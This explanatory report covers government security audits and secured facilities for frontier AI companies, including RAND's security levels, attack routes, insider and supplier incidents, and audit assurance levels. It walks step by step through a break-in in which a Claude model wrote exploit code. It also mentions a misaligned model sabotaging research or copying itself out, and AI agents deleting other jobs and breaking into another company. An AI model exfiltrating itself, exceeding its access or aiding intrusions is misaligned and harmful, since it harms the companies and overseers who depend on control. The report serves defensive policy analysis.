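# Government security audits of frontier AI companies and secured facilities for sensitive AI research

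## What is protected, from whom, and how protection is graded

Government security audits and secured research facilities are two proposed ways to protect frontier AI companies from spies, thieves and saboteurs. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Foreign intelligence services are interested in these companies' finished models, unpublished methods and plans for future models. In an audit, inspectors check how well a company guards these assets at its existing sites. With a secured facility, the most sensitive work moves to a site built from the start to resist an intelligence service.

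The companies themselves treat foreign states as adversaries. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It also cites the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who thinks states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Judging either proposal requires a way to describe what needs guarding and how well a company guards it.

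### Operational security

The US military coined the term "operations security" during the Vietnam War, when a team investigated why certain combat operations had failed. The Department of Defense's *DoD Operations Security (OPSEC) Program* (2012), a directive, still uses the term in a narrow sense, for a process in which staff identify critical information, determine which of their own side's actions an adversary can observe, and judge whether the adversary could piece the observations together in time to use them. Staff then remove the clues or reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *Operations security (OPSEC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes these clues as "generally unclassified", so an adversary can learn critical information without stealing a document. For example, a rival might work out from an AI company's hiring notice and a conference talk which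 method its researchers consider most promising.

People who write about AI companies mostly use the term more broadly, to mean the practices that keep an organisation's people, systems, sites and daily work from exposing what it must protect. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish), for example, includes leaks of whole models and the insertion of hidden backdoors. Official usage in the United States has also broadened. ODNI's *Operations Security*, a page from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes a presidential memorandum that requires every executive agency to identify and protect its most critical assets. The broader sense suits audits better, because an inspector who looked only for observable clues would miss an unlocked server room.

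Cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data, is one part of operational security in this sense. Operational security also covers risks that a firewall cannot stop, such as an engineer who takes a bribe or a whiteboard that faces the street. AI safety is a separate subject. It concerns whether a model behaves harmfully or helps its users do harm, whereas security concerns who can get access to the model. The two subjects overlap when someone steals a model. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights (Thiergart, 2025), pointed out that the thief can remove the safeguards that the makers trained into the model.

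### The assets and how each one leaks

Most discussion concerns a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Someone who copies them can run the model if they also know its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting them. It focuses on weights because they combine the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

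Anyone stealing a frontier model's weights has to copy a very large file, which RAND put at terabytes. Few employees ever need to read the whole file, so a company can keep it on a small number of servers, make staff work through a narrow interface, and cap the rate at which data leave. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, for example, copying one terabyte would take nearly four months, which gives defenders time to notice.

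Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and results that let others build a comparable model. Some are only a few lines of code, which the same capped connection would transmit in a fraction of a second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, observes that someone can also give away an important method in a short conversation or pick one up from a glimpse of a screen. The risk depends on how complicated the method is, how many staff need it, where it is held (code, slides, memory) and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. The study found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to guard. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

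Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but only that model, whereas a stolen method improves every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The gains are large, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that protecting methods cannot wait until a company has a model worth a major theft, because its researchers are already developing the key methods.

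Training data are less secret, since companies scrape much of them from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators. A rival would learn more from the methods for cleaning and selecting the data, which count as algorithmic secrets. Source code falls between weights and methods in how hard it is to protect, because a full training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, too many for anyone to memorise, but many developers have pieces of it on their machines.

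Unreleased models also consist of weights, but outsiders have fewer ways to get at them. Every answer from a model sold to the public reveals something about it. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes distillation, in which outsiders train a smaller model to imitate a larger one from its outputs, and recounts how researchers extracted parts of an OpenAI model by querying it. Outsiders cannot query a model that a company keeps in-house, so they have to go through its staff, suppliers or networks. Protecting plans, such as which model to train next and at which site, is largely a matter of operations security in the traditional military sense, because outsiders can often piece plans together from details that look harmless individually.

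### Theft, sabotage and misuse of access

Security engineers separate confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it works when needed). Theft breaches confidentiality but leaves the company's own copy intact. Sabotage breaches integrity and availability because it damages the asset itself, for example by poisoning training data, planting a backdoor or quietly degrading a training run. A company that is good at preventing one may therefore be poor at preventing the other.

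The commercial incentives differ as well. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, notes that a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime costs the company nothing in peacetime. Thiergart expects sabotage to matter more as rival countries catch up, because a state whose models are already as good as its competitor's gains little by stealing and perhaps a great deal by slowing the competitor down, especially once AI systems do much of AI research. Thiergart bases this forecast on incentives and cites no known case of sabotage at an AI company.

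Misuse of access can lead to either kind of harm. Someone with valid credentials can copy files, alter a model or run it for private ends without breaking in. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. An AI system may also be an insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code could show one team's secrets to another. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go further and class a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, as an insider threat because it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company.

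### RAND's five levels

Most of this debate uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system at each level should stop. The report sorts hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time, money and prior access. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

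| Level and attacker | Resources of one such operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs (OC1) | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2: professionals acting on opportunity (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive interactions, mandatory outside reviews, rewards for reported flaws |
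| SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider threat programme, sweeps for hidden devices, two independent security layers |
| SL4: standard operations by leading state services (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state infrastructure and legal cover | Hardware limits on output rate, no personal devices near the weights, integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors, four layers |
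| SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | A completely isolated network for the weights, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that of top secret intelligence, eight layers |

The classes describe operations, and one country can run several kinds. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that are the highest priorities of the most capable states. The security level a company needs therefore depends on how much a state wants what the company has, and the release of one model can change that.

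RAND then catalogued 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. Four groups are standard in cybersecurity: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and going around it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server. A fifth group is specific to AI and includes distillation. The other four cover eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical entry (up to armed break-in and military takeover), tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate. Many routes need little skill or money. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and a breach at the password company LastPass that began with an unpatched media program on an employee's home computer. Each group can be a separate way in, so strong defences against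 one do not make up for weak defences against another.

To match measures to attackers, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected ratings, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), of how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker. The hypothetical target was an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the corresponding route, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Eight routes were judged infeasible for all attackers below OC4 but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

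The scores refer to a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each operation has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

SL1 and SL2 are largely ordinary good practice, done thoroughly. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 assumes that an attacker may already be inside, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) places both companies at or just below SL3. At SL4, defenders rely on hardware rather than software at critical points, which makes work noticeably slower and less convenient. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5,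 and it defines that level more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart its attackers rather than one that "can likely thwart" them, the wording it uses for SL1 to SL4.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence does not settle the disagreement, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could adopt every measure listed for SL4 and still fall short of the level, which requires keeping out an OC4 attacker.

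### What the scale leaves out

The 2024 report deals almost only with the theft of weights. It sets aside the secrecy of methods, training data and source code, the integrity and availability of models, and customers' misuse of their legitimate access. It also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND says a company would have a significantly harder time defending itself if its own government were willing to use state power against it.

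RAND has since extended the scale. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and level definitions, renamed the old levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weight security level) and added a parallel series, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic secrets, which they call insights. They list 44 attack routes, six of them specific to insights, such as reading over someone's shoulder or drawing a former employee into conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, staff informally limit sensitive work to the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with codewords and lists of authorised staff. ISL4 separates the compartments by encryption and requires staff to report relationships and follow strict travel rules. ISL5 confines the work to approved sites and bars anyone from belonging to more than one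 of the top compartments, and its measures include on-site living quarters.

A company may reasonably be at different levels in the two series, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods. Top-level protection of methods would also restrict many more people than top-level protection of weights, because the methods are in researchers' heads. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 for weights would affect only small groups, because most work in a laboratory needs no direct read access to the frontier model's full weights.

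Protection against sabotage is still mostly ungraded. The 2026 extension, like the original, is about confidentiality. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues also covers integrity and availability. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort by engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. But the draft addresses only the top level, and its first version contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. A company that reports SL3 therefore tells the public something about how hard its weights are to steal, but very little about whether anyone could tamper with them.

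### Audit and relocation

A security audit is an independent check, with access to non-public evidence, of whether an organisation's security meets a stated standard. A model evaluation, by contrast, tests what a model can do. An audit needs a standard and some consequence for failing it. In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security rules, RAND counts both among the four foundations of a working regime, along with capable institutions and a way to verify compliance. Relocation would put the most sensitive models and research in a secured facility, where one authority approves the building, networks, staff access and procedures together against a stated threat. Nevo proposes a version of each. Government teams would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter to find their weaknesses, and the government would own data centres built to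 SL5 at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. A government could adopt audits or relocation alone, though someone would still have to inspect a secured facility, and an audit might show that a company cannot reach the level it needs without moving.

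## How secure the leading companies are now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale at which a company can keep out criminal syndicates but not the intelligence service of a leading state. This is the most direct public evidence, but it is thin, since the rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The other evidence comes from the companies' own disclosures and from known break-ins.

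### A rating made from outside

Two former US officials commented on the record. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that stopping a state like China takes a good deal more than SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that what the companies spend on security does not match the dangers they describe. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen's comment is independent support for the rating only if her study did not draw on the same reviews, which is unclear. Neuberger's comment is an opinion about the companies' effort and does not measure their security.

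Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair, because RAND's levels depend heavily on things outsiders cannot see, such as how many employees can read the weights and whether anyone investigates alarms. An outside reviewer can study published policies, interview former staff and examine internet-facing systems. But the reviewer could still rate a company too low by missing a strong control, or too high by missing a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. The reasoning behind the rating is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which mistake is more likely.

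The objection matters mainly for whether Anthropic is slightly above or slightly below SL3, which only someone with inside access could settle. Anthropic has itself written that it falls short of SL4, the level meant to stop an ordinary operation by a leading state service, so that part of the finding is not really in dispute. OpenAI's placement depends more on the unnamed sources and on Rosen. The reported reviews do not rate Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

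Rosen also explained that to reach a higher level, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten their control over suppliers and restrict what employees can access, and that each of these steps could slow the development of new models. On this account, the companies' lower security is partly a choice. A company that moved to SL4 on its own would be delayed while its competitors carried on.

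### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic publishes the most detailed account of its own weaknesses. Its first *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in February, and the company expects to publish a new one every three to six months. The second, published in August, runs to 186 pages and includes an appendix on the security of model weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's review, summarises that appendix. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together new "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic says that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers.

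This admission is stronger evidence about Anthropic than the newspaper's rating. The company knows its own systems and has commercial reasons to make them sound better than they are, so the admission is probably true. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's competitors, because Anthropic has no more access to their internal systems than RAND had to Anthropic's, and a company that falls short benefits if others appear to fall short too.

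Anthropic's stated scope may also help explain why a reviewer would put the company just below SL3. SL3 requires protection against insiders, but Anthropic excludes "sophisticated" ones. Whether that leaves it short of SL3 depends on which insiders it counts as sophisticated. The scope probably includes an engineer who copies files after a quarrel with a manager, but probably not one whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited and coached.

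Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, a list of the only programs that may run on a machine, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. RAND recommends most of these kinds of measures. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. A two-person rule would still be a good control if it exempted one small emergency team, but close to useless if it exempted every automated process. Readers of the public version cannot tell these cases apart. Anthropic has a decent reason for the redactions, since a list of exceptions would help an attacker, but they leave readers knowing very little about how well the controls work.

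Self-reports can also be incomplete. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) praises the company for revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Even an honest company can report only the gaps it has noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, around 50,000 outside contractors who rate Anthropic's models used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The filters restrict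 what people can do with a model and do not protect its weights, but an unnoticed gap in weight security could distort a self-assessment in the same way.

### Former intelligence officers and closed floors

Public evidence about the other companies mostly concerns people and premises. Constantin, relaying a separate Financial Times article from November 2026, lists several appointments besides OpenAI's recruitment from the CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

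The companies have also restricted access to their offices. OpenAI puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance.

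Hiring and construction show that the companies take espionage seriously enough to spend money on countering it. Former intelligence officers know how a service picks out, approaches and pressures an employee, which few software companies know. But none of this shows how well the defences work. An attacker might reach files on a locked floor over the network, and a company that employs many former spies could still run unpatched software. The measures fall mostly at SL3 on RAND's scale, which is consistent with a company working towards that level.

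Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, that it expects more of them, and that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. Companies can face legal claims over misleading statements in such filings, so the attempts are probably real. The filing is weak evidence of how common they are, because companies list even unlikely risks in these documents.

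Screening also has drawbacks for a company that recruits worldwide. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, on the need for "the best and brightest minds". He acknowledged that this brings some risks, which the company would need to work out.

### Insiders

Insiders can take sensitive material without touching a model's weights. US prosecutors brought a trade-secret case against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who, according to Thiergart, took more than 500 documents on chip design. Such documents could help a competitor build AI hardware, but they would not let anyone run one of Google's models. The case also shows that experience is not enough to prevent such losses, because Google is far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic and has had much longer to build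 up its defences.

The second case is still before the courts. On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI has said that it saw no sign of access to model weights, but this does not address what executives discuss in such a room, such as plans, unreleased results and perhaps the methods behind the next model. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Access controls on files would do little against a microphone, but RAND's SL3 list includes sweeps for hidden devices, which are aimed at this kind of attack.

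### Suppliers

AI companies depend on many outside firms for services such as hosting software, rating model answers and supplying computing power, and attackers can get in through any of these firms. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had used third-party software to get into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The researchers said they could read data that included salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed an intrusion but called it limited, saying that it exposed some customers' contact and account details but not weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its program for rewarding people who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept to the standards of security research.

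Whichever side is right about the danger, the intruders reached salary records and private messages, which an intelligence service could use to find and recruit employees who are short of money or unhappy at work. A break-in that does not reach the model weights can therefore still help attackers prepare a later attempt to steal them.

A few contractors used a similar opening. They worked at data-labelling firms, which produce and check training examples for AI companies, and exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was then one of Anthropic's most capable models and not on general release. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. The contractors got no weights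 or customer data, but they could put questions to the model. An outsider could use such access to learn what an unreleased system can do or to collect its answers for distillation.

Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip in April 2026. It closed the route that day and contained the problem within 90 minutes. This response was fast, but it depended on someone outside the company reporting the problem.

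### Outside intrusions

The oldest of the well-documented intrusions took place at OpenAI in 2023, when a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. According to CryptoSlate, which cites the New York Times, the hacker did not reach code or the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

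The reassuring part of this account depends on the executives' own judgement about who the hacker was. Attribution is hard even for governments, and a state intelligence service has good reason to pose as a lone amateur. The stolen information also matters more than the absence of code might suggest, because a short conversation can reveal an important method and an internal forum contains many conversations.

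An intrusion in July 2026 reached further. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers in India, from a small firm called Hacktron, broke into OpenAI. The fullest account is by 张, in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, who relays the Wall Street Journal. The researchers were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and the attack went through these steps:

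1. On 23 July they found a flaw in the way Discourse, the service that hosts OpenAI's public discussion forum, processes uploaded images.
2. They asked a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, open only to vetted security professionals, to write code that exploited the flaw. It failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had found a method that worked.
3. The code got them into the forum's server, where they collected login tokens, strings of characters that prove to a website who a user is.
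4. The tokens turned out to work on ChatGPT as well, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Through those accounts the researchers could reach the company's private code.

That code includes the "Monorepo", a large repository that, according to the newspaper's sources, holds OpenAI's central algorithmic secrets but no model weights. The researchers read files in it and stopped when they realised they might be looking at sensitive material. To prove they had been there, they proposed adding their team's name to a documentation file, but the change was never accepted. OpenAI says its records show only "limited" reading of code changes and of information about the repository. It fixed the flaws and paid a $6,500 bounty.

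Commentators disagree about the cause. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, calls the case a failure of basic security. A fix for the image flaw already existed, but the forum was running an older version, and the second weakness lay in OpenAI's own sign-in system. People chose the target and recognised how the tokens could be used. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of the security company Abundant Security, stressed the role of AI instead. Saxe estimated that until about a year earlier, only a few thousand people in the world had the skill to find such flaws, and AI agents are now giving less skilled people that ability. The two explanations are compatible, since OpenAI had left weaknesses unfixed and a model released during the attack succeeded where its predecessor had failed. A company that takes weeks to install a fix runs a larger risk than it did when only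 a few thousand people could exploit the delay.

The case is evidence of OpenAI's security level, though not directly of the rating that the Financial Times reported, which concerns model weights. Three people with AI subscriptions reached the company's code in a few days, using no more labour than RAND allots to an OC2 attacker, the second weakest of its five classes. On the route they took, OpenAI's protection of its algorithmic secrets therefore fell far short of what would stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a state. The break-in tested only one route on one day, and OpenAI has since closed that route. After this break-in and an earlier incident with its own AI agents, the company also moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that a security review had found and fixed several serious problems.

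Secrets can also leak without an attack. Source code from Anthropic leaked in spring 2026. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that Chinese readers would have noticed one part of it, a routine Anthropic used to poison models that try to copy its product. People trying to copy the product can look for ways around such a defence once they know how it works.

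### What the lack of a known theft shows

As far as is publicly known, nobody gained access to the weights in any of these cases, and no frontier company's weights have been stolen. The less likely a theft would be to become public, the weaker this is as evidence that the weights are reasonably safe.

Suppose someone starts with a probability *p* that a theft has already taken place, and thinks that a theft would have become known with probability *d*. After hearing of no theft, they should lower their estimate to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 20 per cent and nine thefts in ten would become known, the estimate falls to about 2 per cent, and the silence is strong evidence. If only one theft in four would become known, it falls to about 16 per cent, and the silence is worth very little. (The figures are only for illustration.)

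The incidents suggest that *d* is not high. A theft has to be noticed and then disclosed, and the companies have had trouble with both. OpenAI learned of Hacktron's break-in from Hacktron itself, and a tip alerted Anthropic to the contractors. In another incident at Anthropic, an employee set AI agents to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agents deleted a large number of other jobs. No monitoring covered those agents, so the company found out from the damage. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to learn that its own test agents had broken into another company. OpenAI also did not disclose the 2023 breach for more than a year, and according to RAND's experts, most top-end state attacks stay secret too.

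*d* may be somewhat higher for weights than for other assets, because a copy of the weights is large and slow to move, and companies presumably watch the weights more closely than a discussion forum. The list of incidents is also skewed, since an attack that a company quietly detects and stops seldom makes the news. But a state that had stolen a model would probably run it in secret, so there might be no public product for anyone to recognise.

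A second explanation for the silence is that few of the most capable attackers have tried very hard. Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, argues that until recently China had only limited reasons to steal American models. In his view, Chinese companies seek wide adoption by offering free models that are good enough for many uses, and these have trailed the leading American models by about half a year. The Chinese government blocks American AI services at home and may not want to rely on foreign technology that reflects its designers' views. Chinese developers can also learn from American models by distillation, without breaking in. If this is right, the weights may have been safe in recent years mainly because attackers had too little to gain from stealing them.

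Lohn thinks this is changing. The leading models have begun to give an advantage in cyber operations, and Mythos was not on general sale when he testified in April 2026, so a government that wanted to know what it could do would have had to steal it. The companies also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired software flaws. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. This gives a foreign intelligence service another reason to break into these companies, even if it has no interest in their models.

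Anthropic expects the threat to model weights in particular to grow, partly because of its own defences. As AI companies check customers more strictly and make distillation harder, legitimate access to a model's abilities becomes harder to get and theft becomes more attractive. The company also expects attackers to benefit from better models faster than defenders do, and its weights to spread across more data centres, run by providers whose security varies. A clean record so far is therefore weak evidence that weights will be safe after these changes.

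## What an audit is, and what it can show

In an audit, someone from outside a company checks what a clean public record and the company's own account leave uncertain. An audit has five parts: a standard, access to evidence, independence, a finding, and someone who must act on the finding.

Suppose the standard requires that no single employee can copy a model's weights. The auditor needs to see the permission settings and logs, because the written policy shows only what the company intended. The auditor also has to be independent enough to lose nothing by reporting bad news. The auditor might report that, as of a given date, 12 engineers can each copy the weights alone on two named servers. A board, a customer or a regulator then has to insist on a repair, because the audit itself only describes the problem.

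In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". This definition covers the first four parts. They treat the fifth as a precondition because they think auditing needs meaningful standards that companies have strong incentives to meet.

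Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing the risk that humans lose control of AI, because there are no settled ways to measure that risk and companies make few claims precise enough to check. Security is easier to audit because some measures can be checked directly, such as whether two people must approve access to the weights. But the experts RAND consulted disagreed about what would stop a leading state, so an auditor could say with some authority that a company falls short of SL3, and with much less authority that it has reached SL5.

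Giving auditors access also creates a security risk, because attackers can then steal a company's secrets from the auditor. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

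Independent auditors are hard to find in a small field. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks these conditions are not enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. This seems a fair criticism of audits that only a few hundred specialists could carry out. It applies less to security audits, because many people who can check access controls have spent their careers at banks or telephone companies and know nobody at Anthropic.

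### Checks that resemble an audit

Companies often cite other kinds of checks as evidence of good security. Each answers a narrower question or lacks one of the five parts.

| Check | Who carries it out | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The company | What the company will put its name to | Gaps it has missed or left out |
| Internal audit | Staff or contractors who report to the board | Whether controls work in practice | Whether outsiders should believe the result |
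| Certification (SOC 2, ISO 27001) | An outside firm that the company pays | Whether controls within an agreed scope meet general criteria | Assets outside the scope, and whether the controls would stop a state |
| Penetration test | Authorised attackers | That a particular way in exists | Every route the testers did not try |
| Model evaluation | The company or outside specialists | What a model can do or tends to do | Who could steal or alter it |
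| Resident examination | Outsiders who work inside the company | How practice changes from week to week | Whether the residents stay independent |

Certification comes closest to a full audit. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls. For both, an outsider compares evidence with published criteria, and customers may refuse to sign a contract without the result. But the company largely decides which parts of its business to include, and neither scheme requires it to keep out a specified kind of attacker, so a company could hold both and still be unable to stop a criminal syndicate.

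In a penetration test, testers ignore the list of required controls and look for any way in, often by combining several small weaknesses. Getting in proves that a route exists, but failing to get in is much weaker evidence that there is none, because it shows only that one team with one budget did not find one.

Stationing outside examiners inside a company is new to the AI industry, although regulators in some other industries have long done it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access as employees. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members use company hardware and office space. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such teams to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.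 METR's assignment is also to assess the risks from Anthropic's models, so a security team with the same access would need to examine different things.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. RAND's security levels grade the company's defences. The two scales are independent, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's security is poor.

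| Level | Duration | Access | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, selected internal documents, interviews with key staff | Auditors take the company's statements largely at face value |
| AAL-2: moderate | At least months | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, records of past incidents and decisions, interviews across departments | Auditors test some claims themselves, but catch mistakes more readily than fraud |
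| AAL-3: high | Several years, without a break | Full access to all models, relevant internal communications, authority to examine any system or decision | Automated monitoring looks for training runs that the company has not disclosed |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus training data, physical sites at short notice and hardware that inspectors may take apart | Auditors assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them |

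The levels differ most in how far they guard against a company lying to its auditors. At AAL-1, an auditor might ask for a list of every system that holds a copy of the weights and check those systems. This would expose a badly configured server, but not one that the company had omitted from the list. At AAL-4, several teams that share no staff or tools would check each other's results, software would keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed, and employees could earn a reward for reporting computing power that the company had not declared. Brundage and colleagues compare the result to the verification that a treaty requires.

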